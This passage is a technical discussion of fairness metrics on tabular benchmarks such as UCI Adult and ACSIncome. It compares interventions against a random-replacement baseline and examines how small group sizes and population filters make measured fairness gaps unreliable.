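The limit weights both groups equally, whatever their size, so it doesn't directly give the loss in overall accuracy. With perfect knowledge of everyone's income, the way to reach parity with the smallest loss is to put all the errors in the smaller group. On UCI Adult, this means predicting a high income for 31.0% of women instead of 11.3%. Women are 32.7% of the dataset, so overall accuracy falls by 0.327 × 19.7, or 6.4 points. If the total number of positive predictions is kept fixed, as in the earlier calculation for this threshold, accuracy falls by about 9 points.

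Zhao and Gordon also trained neural networks on UCI Adult with adversarial debiasing. In this method, a second network learns to predict each person's sex from the first network's internal representation, and the first network learns to prevent this. A weight sets how much preventing it counts in the first network's training. The paper gives the sum of the two groups' error rates and the difference between them, and the separate rates in the next table are calculated from these.

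| Weight on debiasing | Men's errors | Women's errors | Sum (points) | Lowest possible sum (points) | Overall errors | Demographic parity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 8.0% | 27.5 | 0.8 | 15.7% | 18.9 |
| 0.1 | 19.7% | 8.1% | 27.8 | 0.7 | 15.9% | 19.0 |
| 1 | 19.6% | 9.0% | 28.6 | 8.4 | 16.2% | 11.3 |
| 5 | 20.1% | 9.4% | 29.5 | 16.5 | 16.6% | 3.2 |
| 50 | 23.6% | 12.4% | 36.0 | 16.9 | 20.1% | 2.8 |
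| Constant "no" | 31.0% | 11.3% | 42.3 | 19.7 | 24.6% | 0 |

The actual sums are far above the limit, because the features don't determine income and the networks make many errors unrelated to parity. The limit therefore matters most on tasks whose features predict the label well.

At the highest weight, the network has a 12.4% error rate on women, compared with 11.3% for a constant prediction. (The overall error rate implies 11.9% for women, which is still worse than the constant.) This doesn't show in the overall results because the network still does better than the constant on men. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 also narrowed the parity gap by less than half a point, so almost all of the extra error did nothing to reduce the gap.

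A population filter or label threshold that changes the base-rate gap also changes this limit. In the KDD census data, which include people without jobs, the gap between men and women is less than half as wide as in UCI Adult, so a method could reach parity with fewer errors there even if it is no better.

A perfect model satisfies equalized odds whatever the groups' base rates, because its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is 0% in every group. *FairBalance* (Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies, 2021) targets equalized odds for this reason. This reasoning assumes that the labels are correct and fair. If the labels record biased decisions, such as past hiring, a perfect model reproduces the bias and still satisfies equalized odds, while measuring demographic parity would reveal the difference between groups.

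### Parity and equalized odds together

A model can satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds only if the groups have equal base rates or its predictions carry no information about the label. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, give a short proof of this result, which they credit to earlier work as well. Let t be the true positive rate and f the false positive rate, both the same in each group, as equalized odds requires. The share of a group with a positive prediction is then bt + (1 − b)f, and the difference between the groups is:

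Demographic parity gap = (b_A − b_B)(t − f)

If a model has the same true positive rate t and false positive rate f in both groups, its parity gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or t equals f. When t equals f, people whose true label is "yes" are no more likely to get a positive prediction than people whose true label is "no", so the predictions are unrelated to the true label. When the base rates differ, a more accurate model has a larger t − f and therefore a wider parity gap. For a perfect model, the parity gap equals the base-rate gap.

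The paper's hypothetical example is a bank that preselects mortgage applications. A third of the 6,000 experienced workers would repay on time, compared with 10% of the 2,000 young workers. The paper compares three classifiers, and the accuracies and lifts below are calculated from its counts.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B | Classifier C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preselected, experienced / young | 30% / 30% | 43% / 34% | 30% / 30% |
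| True positive rate | 30% / 30% | 70% / 70% | 70% / 70% |
| False positive rate | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% | 10% / 26% |
| Overall accuracy | 59% | 70% | 81% |
| Lift, experienced workers (points) | −10 | 3 | 17 |
| Lift, young workers (points) | −24 | −20 | −16 |

Classifier A satisfies every criterion, but it selects 30% of applicants regardless of whether they would repay. Classifier B satisfies equalized odds but not parity. Classifier C satisfies parity and equal opportunity, but it selects young workers who would not repay at more than twice the rate of experienced workers who would not. Only Classifier C has positive overall lift, at 8.5 points, and all of it comes from experienced workers.

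Most real models satisfy neither criterion exactly. In that case, the parity gap has three parts:

(b_A − b_B)(t_A − f_A) + b_B(t_A − t_B) + (1 − b_B)(f_A − f_B)

In the invented table of 200 people, the parity gap of 23 points has three parts, of 10, 1 and 12 points. The first comes from the difference in base rates, and the other two come from differences between the groups in the model's true and false positive rates. An intervention that achieved equalized odds by giving group B the same true and false positive rates as group A would remove those two parts, 13 points in total, but leave the 10 points from base rates.

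Readers can also use the formula to check published results. The last two parts together can't exceed the equalized odds gap, so the first part can't exceed the sum of the parity gap and the equalized odds gap. If a paper reports gaps of 2 points on both criteria for UCI Adult, where the base-rate gap between men and women is 19.7 points, then t − f is at most 4/19.7, or about 20 points, and the model's balanced accuracy is at most about 60%. This shows that the model has learned little, even if the paper reports only its raw accuracy.

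### A constant predictor has no gap on any of the three criteria

If a model predicts "no" for everyone, its positive prediction rate, true positive rate and false positive rate are zero in every group. If it predicts "yes" for everyone, all three are 100% in every group. The demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds gaps are therefore zero in both cases.

A constant prediction therefore closes all three gaps on any benchmark and lowers accuracy by the model's lift. For Ding and colleagues' boosted trees on ACSMobility, that loss is only 2.1 points, so a method that closed every gap there while losing 2 points of accuracy would be hardly any better than a constant prediction.

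Ding and colleagues found that a model adjusted to satisfy parity in one state may violate it in another. A constant predictor also looks robust, because its parity gap is zero in every state and year. A stable gap is therefore evidence of a robust method only if the model also has lift.

Comparing error rates between groups does expose the constant predictor. Always predicting "no" is wrong for everyone whose true label is "yes", so each group's error rate equals its base rate, and the gap in error rates equals the gap in base rates. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses the gap in error rates as one of four fairness measures. Of the 17 methods tested, Learning Fair Representations ranked first on demographic parity but 15th on the error-rate gap. It also reduced predictive performance in more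 cases than any other method. A method whose predictions approach a constant would produce this pattern, although demographic parity and the error-rate gap also tend to conflict slightly across the other methods.

### The mixing line

Between the original model and the constant lies a whole range of predictors that need no fairness method. Take the original model's predictions, choose a random fraction λ of people, and give them the majority label instead. If the original model has accuracy A, baseline M, lift L and gap G, then:

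- Accuracy becomes (1 − λ)A + λM, which is M + (1 − λ)L.
- The gap becomes (1 − λ)G, on each of the three criteria.

Lift and gaps shrink by the same proportion, so the results form a straight line from the original model to the constant predictor. At a remaining gap of G′, the accuracy on the line is M + L × G′/G, where M is the constant's accuracy, L is the original model's lift over it, and G is the original model's gap. A useful intervention has to be more accurate than that, which means keeping a larger share of the model's lift than of its gap.

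The test needs only four published numbers and a baseline. It should be easy to pass, because random replacement uses no information about group membership or which predictions are doubtful. Organizations shouldn't use random replacement in practice, since two people with identical records could receive different decisions by chance.

*Fairea* (Hort, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced this baseline and used it to test 12 methods. In 15% of cases, the method's trade-off between fairness and accuracy was worse than the baseline's. In another 34%, the method reduced accuracy and widened the gap. The code and raw results are in maxhort's *Fairea* repository on GitHub.

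Chen and colleagues extended the test to 17 methods, five datasets and seven kinds of model, with 50 runs of each combination. They replaced predictions in steps of 10%, up to 100%, and averaged the results over repeated random draws. Accuracy does not require this simulation because the formula gives the line directly, but other performance measures, such as the F1 score, follow a curve.

A quarter of the cases lost both performance and fairness. Reweighing, which gives each combination of group and label a different weight in training, did best by this test. It beat the baseline or improved both measures in 77% of cases. A version of a post-processing method for equalized odds did worst, with 13%.

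The methods did worst on the most imbalanced dataset, a bank's marketing records with a baseline of 87.3%, and best on the most balanced, criminal records with a baseline of 54.5%. Chen and colleagues suggest that balanced data are easier to classify. Another possible explanation is that on a skewed dataset the model's accuracy is only slightly above the baseline, so randomly replacing its predictions loses little accuracy, and a method has to reduce bias with very little loss of accuracy to do better. Five datasets that also differ in size and subject are not enough to separate the two explanations.

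The slope of the line, L/G, is the accuracy lost through random replacement for each point of gap removed. It is 8.9/18.9, or about 0.47 points, in Zhao and Gordon's results for UCI Adult, and 18.6/17.7, or 1.05 points, in Ding and colleagues' national results for ACSIncome. Removing 10 points of gap at random therefore lowers accuracy by less than 5 points on UCI Adult and more than 10 on ACSIncome. The UCI Adult gap is between men and women and the ACSIncome gap is between White and Black people, so the base rate isn't the only reason for the difference. Even so, a method that removed 10 points of gap and lost 7 points of accuracy would do worse than random replacement on UCI Adult and better on ACSIncome.

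On UCI Adult, adversarial debiasing makes fewer errors than random replacement at the same gap for most settings. With a weight of 5, its error rate is 16.6%, compared with 23.1% for random replacement. With a weight of 50, the advantage falls from 6.5 percentage points to about 3. With the lowest weight, 0.1, the method slightly increases both the error rate and the gap.

### Two interventions on ACSIncome

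In the national comparison described earlier, Ding and colleagues applied Learning Fair Representations and post-processing to one ACSIncome model for the whole country. They also trained and adjusted a separate model for each state and combined the results. The line values below use the national baseline of 63.1%.

| | Accuracy | Parity gap (points) | Lift kept | Gap kept | Accuracy on the line | Distance from the line (points) |
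|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **National** | | | | | | |
| No intervention | 81.7% | 17.7 | | | | |
| Learning Fair Representations | 78.7% | 16.6 | 84% | 94% | 80.5% | −1.8 |
| Post-processing | 79.2% | 0.3 | 87% | 2% | 63.4% | +15.8 |
| **State by state** | | | | | | |
| No intervention | 82.8% | 16.9 | | | | |
| Learning Fair Representations | 79.4% | 14.0 | 83% | 83% | 79.4% | 0.0 |
| Post-processing | 80.2% | 0.6 (reversed) | 87% | 4% | 63.8% | +16.4 |

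Post-processing is well above the line, probably because changing a group's cut-off affects only people with scores close to it, whose labels the model is least sure of. Random replacement also changes predictions the model is confident about.

Learning Fair Representations does worse than random replacement nationally. Giving a random 16% of people the majority label would have produced the same accuracy, 78.7%, with a smaller gap of 14.8 points. As Ding and colleagues point out, working state by state raised the method's accuracy and narrowed its gap. These improvements were only enough to match random replacement.

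These conclusions hardly depend on the baseline, because Learning Fair Representations keeps so much of the gap that its point on the line is close to the original model. Lowering the baseline by 3 points would lower the national line value by only 0.2. The confidence intervals are narrow, at about 0.1 points for accuracy and 0.2 to 0.3 for the gap.

The settings are a better reason for caution. Ding and colleagues took them from a tutorial for UCI Adult, and searching for settings on ACSIncome might produce better results. Their figures show only that the method failed with these settings.

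Post-processing to achieve parity reduced accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by close to 5% in others. Differences in base rates and group sizes probably explain part of this variation, since both affect how many predictions an intervention has to change.

### FairTFM on 120 tasks

Kenfack and colleagues trained FairTFM on artificial tables to make fair predictions on new tables. In each training table, they choose a random column as the protected attribute. One part of the model predicts the label, while another is trained to predict the protected attribute from the model's internal representation. They reverse the training signal from the second part, so the model learns to discard information about the attribute. At test time, the model takes a set of labeled examples and predicts the remaining labels without further training.

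The number in each version's name is the weight on this second goal. The table gives averages over the 120 folktables tasks. TabICLv2 is the most accurate ordinary model tested, and FairPFN is an earlier model trained for a different, causal idea of fairness.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC | Demographic parity gap (points) | Equalized odds gap (points) | Equal opportunity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
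| TabICLv2 | 77.1% | 0.802 | 12.0 | 14.0 | 9.6 |
| Logistic regression | 72.8% | 0.733 | 10.7 | 13.4 | 9.4 |
| FairTFM-0.7 | 72.9% | 0.754 | 7.7 | 9.8 | 6.5 |
| FairTFM-1.0 | 72.6% | 0.751 | 7.5 | 9.1 | 6.4 |
| FairTFM-10 | 71.1% | 0.743 | 6.3 | 7.6 | 5.1 |
| FairTFM-25 | 68.8% | 0.731 | 5.9 | 7.2 | 2.5 |
| FairPFN | 69.0% | 0.695 | 4.3 | 7.8 | 6.9 |

The paper doesn't include a constant predictor or a mixing line. The next table adds the line from TabICLv2 to a constant predictor with an accuracy of 64.0%, the average of the five national baselines. Its values are calculated here from the published averages. The averages are enough because replacing the same fraction of predictions on every task shrinks the average lift and the average gaps by that fraction.

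| Model | Accuracy | Line at the same parity gap | Distance, demographic parity (points) | Distance, equalized odds (points) | Distance, equal opportunity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairTFM-0.7 | 72.9% | 72.4% | +0.5 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| FairTFM-1.0 | 72.6% | 72.2% | +0.4 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| FairTFM-10 | 71.1% | 70.9% | +0.2 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| FairTFM-25 | 68.8% | 70.4% | −1.6 | −1.9 | +1.4 |
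| FairPFN | 69.0% | 68.7% | +0.3 | −2.3 | −4.4 |

The three milder versions of FairTFM lie almost exactly on the line for all three criteria. FairTFM-25 falls below it on demographic parity and equalized odds but lies above it on equal opportunity. Kenfack and colleagues observe that their best combinations of accuracy and fairness follow "a nearly linear path" and treat this as a sign that the weight gives good control over the trade-off, but random replacement also produces a straight line.

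The paper also stresses that FairTFM-0.7 beats logistic regression on every measure. Replacing TabICLv2's predictions with the majority label for a random 32% of people would nearly match this. Accuracy would be 72.9%, with gaps of 8.2, 9.5 and 6.5 points on the three criteria, which beats logistic regression on everything except AUC.

The baseline is the weakest part of this calculation because it comes from national data, not from the tasks themselves. The half-point advantage of FairTFM-0.7, the mildest version, is not secure, since it would fall below the line on demographic parity if the true average were above about 65.4%. FairTFM-25, the strictest version, would reach the line only if the average were below about 60.8%, so its result is fairly secure. Using the unfiltered ACSEmployment baseline, which includes children, would lower the average only to 63.5%.

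FairTFM uses a small network, chosen to isolate the effect of fairness training, and TabICLv2 is a much stronger model, so part of FairTFM's loss of accuracy comes from its size. On ten of the tasks, the researchers compared FairTFM-0.7 with an ordinary model of the same design and training budget. The two had very similar accuracy, but FairTFM-0.7's parity and equalized odds gaps were consistently smaller. A smaller gap at the same accuracy is above the mixing line whatever the baseline, so the training method seems to work. However, it hasn't yet produced a model that clearly improves on randomly changing the best ordinary model's predictions.

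FairTFM also isn't given the group of the person whose label it predicts. This makes its task harder than that of Ding and colleagues' post-processing, which sets a separate cut-off for each group. The difference helps explain why FairTFM falls far short of 15 points above the line. It doesn't explain a failure to beat the line, because random replacement doesn't use group membership either.

The published averages come from the last saved version of each model. Kenfack and colleagues report better trade-offs from some earlier versions, but choosing among them would require separate validation data.

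FairTFM-25 has an AUC of 0.731, so it isn't simply acting as a constant predictor. Moving TabICLv2 along the line to the same parity gap would reduce its AUC to about 0.57 if every replaced prediction were set to the lowest score. Tests on income data from Alabama also suggest that FairTFM-25's training removes information selectively. A separate model could predict the protected attribute from the ordinary network's internal representation with an AUC of 0.746, but from FairTFM-25's with an AUC of only 0.542, which is close to guessing.

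Logistic regression, with an AUC of 0.733, ranks people about as well as FairTFM-25, but its accuracy is 4 points higher. FairTFM-25 may therefore lose much of its accuracy because its scores are badly matched to the usual 50% cut-off. A researcher could test this by choosing a new cut-off on validation data and remeasuring the accuracy and all three gaps. If the accuracy recovers and the gaps stay small, FairTFM-25 would move above the line. If the gaps widen, part of its apparent fairness came from predicting the same label for too many people.

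## How many positive cases each group has left

A filter can balance the labels and still leave too few people to measure a gap between groups. A true positive rate rests only on a group's positive cases, so its precision depends on how many of them are in the test set. If n is the number of people from the group in the test set, b the group's base rate and t its true positive rate, then nb is the number of positive cases and the standard error is:

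SE(t) = √(t(1 − t) / (nb))

About 95% of measured rates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. For a group with 2,000 people in the test set and a true positive rate of 0.5, where the standard error is largest, the 95% margin of error is 6.9 percentage points at a base rate of 10% (200 positive cases) and 3.5 points at a base rate of 40% (800 positive cases).

For the gap between two groups, the errors combine:

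SE(t_A − t_B) = √(SE(t_A)² + SE(t_B)²)

With 200 positive cases in each group, the margin of error for the gap is 9.8 points. Because the group with fewer positive cases limits how small the margin can get, raising the other group to 800 lowers it only to 7.7 points, and even an unlimited number in that group would leave it at 6.9.

The demographic parity gap uses everyone in each group. If a group has n people and the model predicts "yes" for a proportion p of them, the standard error of p is √(p(1 − p)/n). The next table compares the two gaps for groups of 2,000 people each, assuming a true positive rate of 50% and a model that predicts "yes" as often as the positive label occurs.

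| Base rate | Positive cases per group | Margin, equal opportunity gap (points) | Margin, demographic parity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40 | 21.9 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 200 | 9.8 | 1.9 |
| 40% | 800 | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 4.4 | 3.1 |

*Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (Ji, Smyth and Steyvers, 2020) simulates a case with more typical proportions. The smaller group was 20% of the data, both groups had a base rate of 20%, and the true positive rates were 95% and 90%. Measuring this 5-point gap to within 1 point, with a 95% chance of success, required at least 96,000 labeled people. The formula above gives about 98,000 if the smaller group has the lower true positive rate.

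Common test sets are far smaller. Ji and colleagues' test sets have 10,054 people for UCI Adult and 334 for German Credit, a table of loan applicants. If both age groups in German Credit have the same base rate, the smaller group has about 12 positive cases in the test set. When Ji and colleagues drew random samples of 50 to 200 people from four fairness datasets, many measured gaps were two or three times the true gap, and a fairly large share had the wrong sign.

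*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) points out that when a group has very few people, a test can hardly ever reject the hypothesis that the model is perfectly fair. A gap that isn't statistically significant is therefore weak evidence of fairness unless its margin of error is small.

### Every possible result for 56 people

In *Properties of fairness measures*, Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024) studied the same problem without choosing a dataset or a model. They generated all 553,270,671 possible confusion matrices for 56 people in two groups. Each matrix summarizes a model's possible results as eight counts: the true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives in each group. They chose 56 because it is divisible by eight and the matrices fit into 32 GB of memory.

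For each matrix they calculated the gap between the groups in six measures: accuracy, positive predictions, true positive rate, false positive rate, precision, and the share of "no" predictions that are correct. These measures fall into three pairs. They compared the distribution of each gap at five base rates and five group sizes, from 1/28 to 27/28 of the people, and checked eight properties.

| Property | Accuracy gap and demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap and false positive rate gap | Precision gap and its counterpart for "no" |
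|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution at every base rate | No | No | No |
| Same distribution at every group size | No | Yes, apart from undefined values | No |
| Always many distinct values | Yes | No | No |
| Always symmetrical around zero | Yes | Yes | No |
| Same distribution if the two labels' shares swap | Yes | No | No |
| Same distribution if the two groups' sizes swap | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nearly constant chance of exactly zero | Yes | No | No |
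| Undefined when | A group is empty | A group has no positives (or no negatives) | A group has no "yes" (or no "no") predictions |

The smallest base rate, 1/28, leaves two positive cases among the 56 people, so the equal opportunity gap can only be undefined, zero or 100 points. There are ten ways to divide the two cases between the groups and between correct and wrong predictions. In six, both cases are in the same group, so the other group has no true positive rate and the gap is undefined. In the other four, each group has one positive case. The gap is zero in the two where the model classifies both cases correctly or both wrongly, and 100 points in the two where it classifies only one correctly.

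Each extra positive case adds one possible value to a group's true positive rate. A group with five positive cases can only have a rate of 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. The demographic parity gap doesn't become this coarse when positives are rare, because its denominators are the group sizes, which don't depend on how many positives there are.

### Are all the matrices equally likely?

Brzezinski and colleagues count every matrix once, which treats them all as equally likely, though real models produce some more often than others. At the 1/28 base rate, about 0.6% of the matrices are at least as accurate as a model that always predicts "no". Brzezinski and colleagues accept that equal weighting is a strong assumption, but they defend it because it requires the least knowledge of the task, because people working with rare positives often accept lower accuracy to find more of them, and because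 models can fail temporarily when the data change. They also say that using only 56 people may exaggerate how often a gap is undefined or zero, though the eight properties hold for any number of people.

The frequencies in their histograms therefore don't predict how often a real benchmark will report a zero. But the measured gap is coarse because of the denominators, and more realistic assumptions can make misleading zeros more common. Suppose each group has five positive cases. If all possible pairs of counts are weighted equally, the measured gap is exactly zero one time in six. If the model's true rate of finding positives is 90% in both groups, the measured gap is zero 46% of the time. Even if the true rates are 90% in one group and 50% in the other, a gap of 40 points, the measured gap is zero about 10% of the time.

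### The same measures on trained models

Brzezinski and colleagues also trained models on subsets of UCI Adult, each with 1,100 people. In one series, they kept the numbers of men and women equal and gave both the same base rate, which they set to one of 15 values from 1% to 99%. At a base rate of 10%, a subset has 55 women and 55 men with high incomes, and 495 women and 495 men without. In a second series, they varied the share of women and kept the labels balanced. The example counts in the paper are for this second case, with 10% women.

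They trained six kinds of model with default settings: k-nearest neighbors, naive Bayes, a decision tree, logistic regression, a random forest and a small neural network. For each subset, they repeated a random split 50 times, training on 67% of the people and testing on the other 33%, or about 363 people. A test set of that size has about 18 positive cases of each sex at a base rate of 10%, and about two of each sex at 1%.

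The accuracy gap and the demographic parity gap varied least. The equal opportunity gap became unstable when positives were rare, and the false positive rate gap did so when negatives were rare. The two gaps based on predicted labels were the least stable. Changing the share of women had much less effect than changing the base rate.

Demographic parity stayed stable partly because some models had stopped predicting "yes". At a base rate of 1%, the random forest found only 3% of the positives on average, and k-nearest neighbors had an AUC of 0.500 in every repetition, as a constant predictor would. The experiment also mixes two effects, because rare positives make a model harder to train and to test.

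*Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) found a similar pattern in models that predict people's occupations. With samples of 10,000 or 20,000, the gap in true positive rates between male and female surgeons sometimes changed sign from one sample to the next. The gap in positive predictions, which measures demographic parity, was steadier, and the study recommends it for small datasets. However, it doesn't show whether the model finds qualified people equally often in both groups.

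### Black residents of Maine

Kenfack and colleagues evaluated FairTFM on tables of roughly 3,500 to 12,000 people and used a random fifth of each, or about 700 to 2,400 people, for testing. If each test set were split evenly into two groups with the national ACSIncome base rate, the margin of error for the equal opportunity gap would be about 12 percentage points in the smallest set and 7 in the largest.

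The race comparisons are much less precise in some states. In Maine, one of the eight states, the Black population rose from 16,906 to 22,106 over five years of census survey data (Bangor Daily News, 2023). At the survey file's 1% sampling rate, the 2018 data should include about 170 to 220 Black people of all ages. The next table assumes 200, with a fifth in the test set. For each task, the table applies the share of the national survey that the filter keeps and the national base rate.

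| Task | Black people in the table | In the test set | Positive cases | Margin for a true positive rate of 50% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSEmployment, all ages | 200 | 40 | 18 | 23 |
| ACSIncome | 103 | 21 | 8 | 35 |
| ACSTravelTime | 91 | 18 | 8 | 35 |
| ACSPublicCoverage | 70 | 14 | 4 | 49 |
| ACSMobility | 38 | 8 | 6 | 40 |

These are rough estimates, because Black residents of Maine may differ from the national average in age, work and income. Maine's ACSMobility table should also have only about 2,600 people, fewer than the smallest size Kenfack and colleagues give, so they may have built it differently. But no plausible correction would turn eight positive cases into several hundred. Demographic parity is also imprecise here, with a margin of error of about 20 points for 21 people and a positive prediction rate of 30%.

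The formula becomes unreliable at these sizes. If the model finds all eight positives, the formula gives a margin of zero, while the Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, runs from 68% to 100%. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the test set, also fail when samples are extremely small.

The formula also assumes people are independent. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Public Use Microdata Sample (PUMS) Accuracy of the Data (2016)*, the public file is a sample of whole housing units and includes everyone in them. *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics* (2022) notes that folktables treats the records only as individuals. Relatives often share a race and an address history, so 200 people in the file may provide less information than 200 unrelated people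 would. If each household contributes two people and the model's errors on them have a correlation of 0.5, the margins are about 22% wider.

Alabama, another of the eight states, has far more Black residents. The Maryland Department of Planning's *Race And Hispanic Origin Population Estimates for the United States and States* lists 1,368,358 in 2024, or 28% of the state's Black and White population. An ACSIncome table of 12,000 people with that mix would have about 670 Black people in its test set and, at the national base rate, about 250 positive cases. The margin would be about 6 points instead of 35. It would be somewhat wider if the share of Black workers earning more than $50,000 is lower in Alabama than nationally.

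### Averaging does not remove the noise

Kenfack and colleagues report averages over 120 tasks, only five of which compare races in Maine. They use absolute gaps, so a random error in either direction counts as unfairness. Averaging signed gaps would cancel such errors.

Suppose a model has a true positive rate of 50% for both races and the test set has eight Black positives. Even if the rate for White people were known exactly, the average absolute gap would be about 14 points. If the model's true positive rate were 98% for both races, the average would be about 3 points. The model is equally fair by this criterion in both cases, but the measured gap is smaller in the second because a measured rate varies less when the true rate is close to 100%. Models that predict the same label for nearly everyone therefore have an advantage on small test sets, and FairTFM's smaller average gaps could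 partly reflect this. The five Maine tasks are too few to explain much of the difference alone, since changing the gap by 11 points on each would change the 120-task average by less than half a point.

### A narrower filter never adds positive cases

The margin in the first example fell from 7 points to 3.5 because the base rate rose while the group still had 2,000 people. A filter can't raise the base rate without shrinking the group, because it only removes people. If it removes 1,500 people with the label "no", the base rate rises from 10% to 40%, but the group still has 200 positive cases and a margin of 6.9 points. The false positive rate becomes less precise because the group has only 300 negative cases instead of 1,800. If that rate is 10%, its margin grows from 1.4 to 3.4 points.

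Removing children from ACSEmployment barely changes how precisely the true positive rate can be estimated, because almost none of them have jobs. ACSMobility is different because its age filter removes many people with each label. *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji, 2025) lists the 2018 table sizes for Alabama.

| Task | People in Alabama |
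|---|---|
| ACSEmployment | 47,777 |
| ACSIncome | 22,268 |
| ACSTravelTime | 19,492 |
| ACSPublicCoverage | 18,525 |
| ACSMobility | 8,625 |

The employment table probably includes everyone in the state's file. If 90% stayed at the same address, it has about 43,000 stayers and 4,800 movers. At the national base rate, the ACSMobility table has about 6,300 stayers and 2,300 movers. The filter makes a model's lift easier to see, but it discards 85% of the stayers and half of the movers. If the underlying rates are the same, the margin of error becomes 2.6 times as wide for the true positive rate and 1.4 times as wide for the false positive rate.

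Lowering a label threshold can increase the number of positive cases without adding people. Ding and colleagues' intervals were widest at high income thresholds because fewer people were labeled positive there. Copying positive records adds rows but no new information.

### Pooling years or states

Cross-validation is the easiest way to get more test cases. The researcher divides the table into five parts and tests on each in turn, so every person is tested once. *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* used this method on 80% of each table. Cross-validation on all of Maine's ACSIncome table would raise the number of Black positives from about 8 to 38 and reduce the margin from 35 points to 16. Repeating the split with other random seeds adds no more people.

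Pooling five years of data has a similar effect. The U.S. Census Bureau says its 2012–2016 file contains the same sample as the five one-year files, almost 16 million person records. If a fifth of five years of data were held out for testing, Maine's test set would have about 40 positive cases among Black people. A margin of error of 5 percentage points requires 384 cases, which would take nearly 50 years of data if the population stayed at its 2018 level.

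The pooled data also cover several years instead of one, and adjusting incomes for inflation changes who is above a $50,000 threshold. The five-year files include adjusted weights and inflation factors, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Public Use Microdata Sample (PUMS) Documentation*. A researcher who stacks one-year files has to make those adjustments separately.

Pooling states is a faster way to add people. *FairFed* (Ezzeldin, Yan and colleagues, 2021) uses ACSIncome tables that range from 3,064 people in Wyoming to 195,665 in California. Its method trains one model across many local datasets without moving the records. When a local dataset has no positive cases in one group, its equal opportunity gap is undefined, so the method compares local and overall accuracy instead.

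A pooled model may fit some states worse. *FedIncome* (2026) predicted income as a number and compared models trained across all 50 states with models trained on one state alone. On data from a later period, the 50-state models predicted better in 46 states and worse in Hawaii, California, New York and Texas. California, New York and Texas each had more than 25,000 training records, so they had less to gain from other states' data.

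Training on many states and testing on one does not increase the number of local test cases. Pooling the test sets does, but it measures a different gap. Suppose a model finds 80% of each group's positives in one state and 60% in another. If 80% of group A's positives live in the first state and 80% of group B's in the second, the pooled true positive rates are 76% for A and 64% for B. The pooled data have an equal opportunity gap of 12 points, although neither state has a gap.

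## Choosing a filter and testing whether the findings depend on it

A filter can change the baseline, the gap between groups and the margin of error, so a researcher needs a reason for choosing a particular filter and a way to check whether the results depend on it.

### The argument for a harder task

Ding and colleagues give difficulty as the reason for only one of their five filters, the age limits on ACSMobility. The full argument is that a benchmark should separate good methods from bad ones, but a very common label narrows the gap between their accuracies. A filter can widen that gap by removing people who have that label.

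The ACSEmployment and ACSPublicCoverage filters remove easy cases but make the labels less balanced. A "harder" task can mean more balanced labels or fewer easy cases, so a researcher should say which of these the filter is meant to achieve.

*Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) introduced FairGround, a collection of 44 tabular fairness datasets with software for loading them. Pairing each dataset with different protected attributes gives 136 test scenarios. For researchers who can't run them all, an algorithm picks a smaller set. It compares scenarios by how much each of seven interventions changes performance and fairness relative to plain logistic regression. It starts with the scenario whose results correlate least with the rest, then keeps adding the one that correlates least with those already chosen. The assumption is that datasets on which the interventions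 behave differently make more informative benchmarks, which holds only if the differences are real.

Noise can also produce low correlations. If a dataset is so small that the ranking of the interventions is mostly due to chance, it will correlate weakly with the rankings on other datasets. The second scenario in FairGround's five-scenario collection uses a heart disease table with 303 patients, so a 30% test set would hold about 91. Noise may not be why this scenario was selected, but a benchmark selected for disagreement should also include evidence that the interventions keep their ranking when tested on different people from the same table.

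### Changing the metric and keeping the people

A critic of filtering can agree that models' accuracies are closer together when one label is very common, but blame the metric rather than the population. Suppose 90% of people stayed at the same address, and two models predict who moved, one with an AUC of 0.74 and the other with 0.80. Under the normal approximation used earlier, their best possible accuracies differ by only about 0.3 points. If each model instead flags the 10% of people it ranks as most likely to have moved, the weaker model finds about 30% of the movers and the stronger one about 38%. Their balanced accuracies are then 61.3% and 65.7%, a difference of 4.4 points with no one filtered out.

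Balanced accuracy is noisier than accuracy here because half of it depends on the tenth of people who moved, so the evidence improves less than the difference grows. But keeping everyone retains all the movers, while the ACSMobility age filter discards about half of them. When researchers can choose the cut-off, changing the metric is usually a better remedy for skewed labels than filtering.

Some decisions do use the most likely label, as a defender of the filter could point out. For those decisions, a constant prediction is close to the best possible choice for the full population. The benchmark should report that finding, which a filter would hide.

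Filtering is better justified when a rule determines the label. For example, young children don't have jobs, and a model that learns this rule scores higher on accuracy, balanced accuracy and AUC. An age filter removes this advantage, which no standard metric does.

### Populations that match no decision

Few lenders, landlords or agencies make decisions about everyone aged 19 to 34 and nobody else. A benchmark restricted to this group can still be used to compare methods, as people usually argue, but only if the methods would rank in the same order among the people whom a real decision affects.

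In FairGround, Simson and colleagues trained models to predict how well each intervention would work on a dataset from that dataset's characteristics. The difference in base rates between groups was critical for some interventions and negligible for others. A filter that changes this difference could therefore help one method more than another, even when both use data from the same survey.

### Filters chosen after the results

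A researcher who tries several filters and reports only one can make a method look better than it is. Suppose a researcher compares two equally good methods on five filters. If the five results were independent, the preferred method would have a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of coming out ahead at least once. It would have about a 12% chance of at least one statistically significant win, compared with 2.5% for a single filter. Real filters select many of the same people, so the true chances would be lower, but they would still rise with each filter tried.

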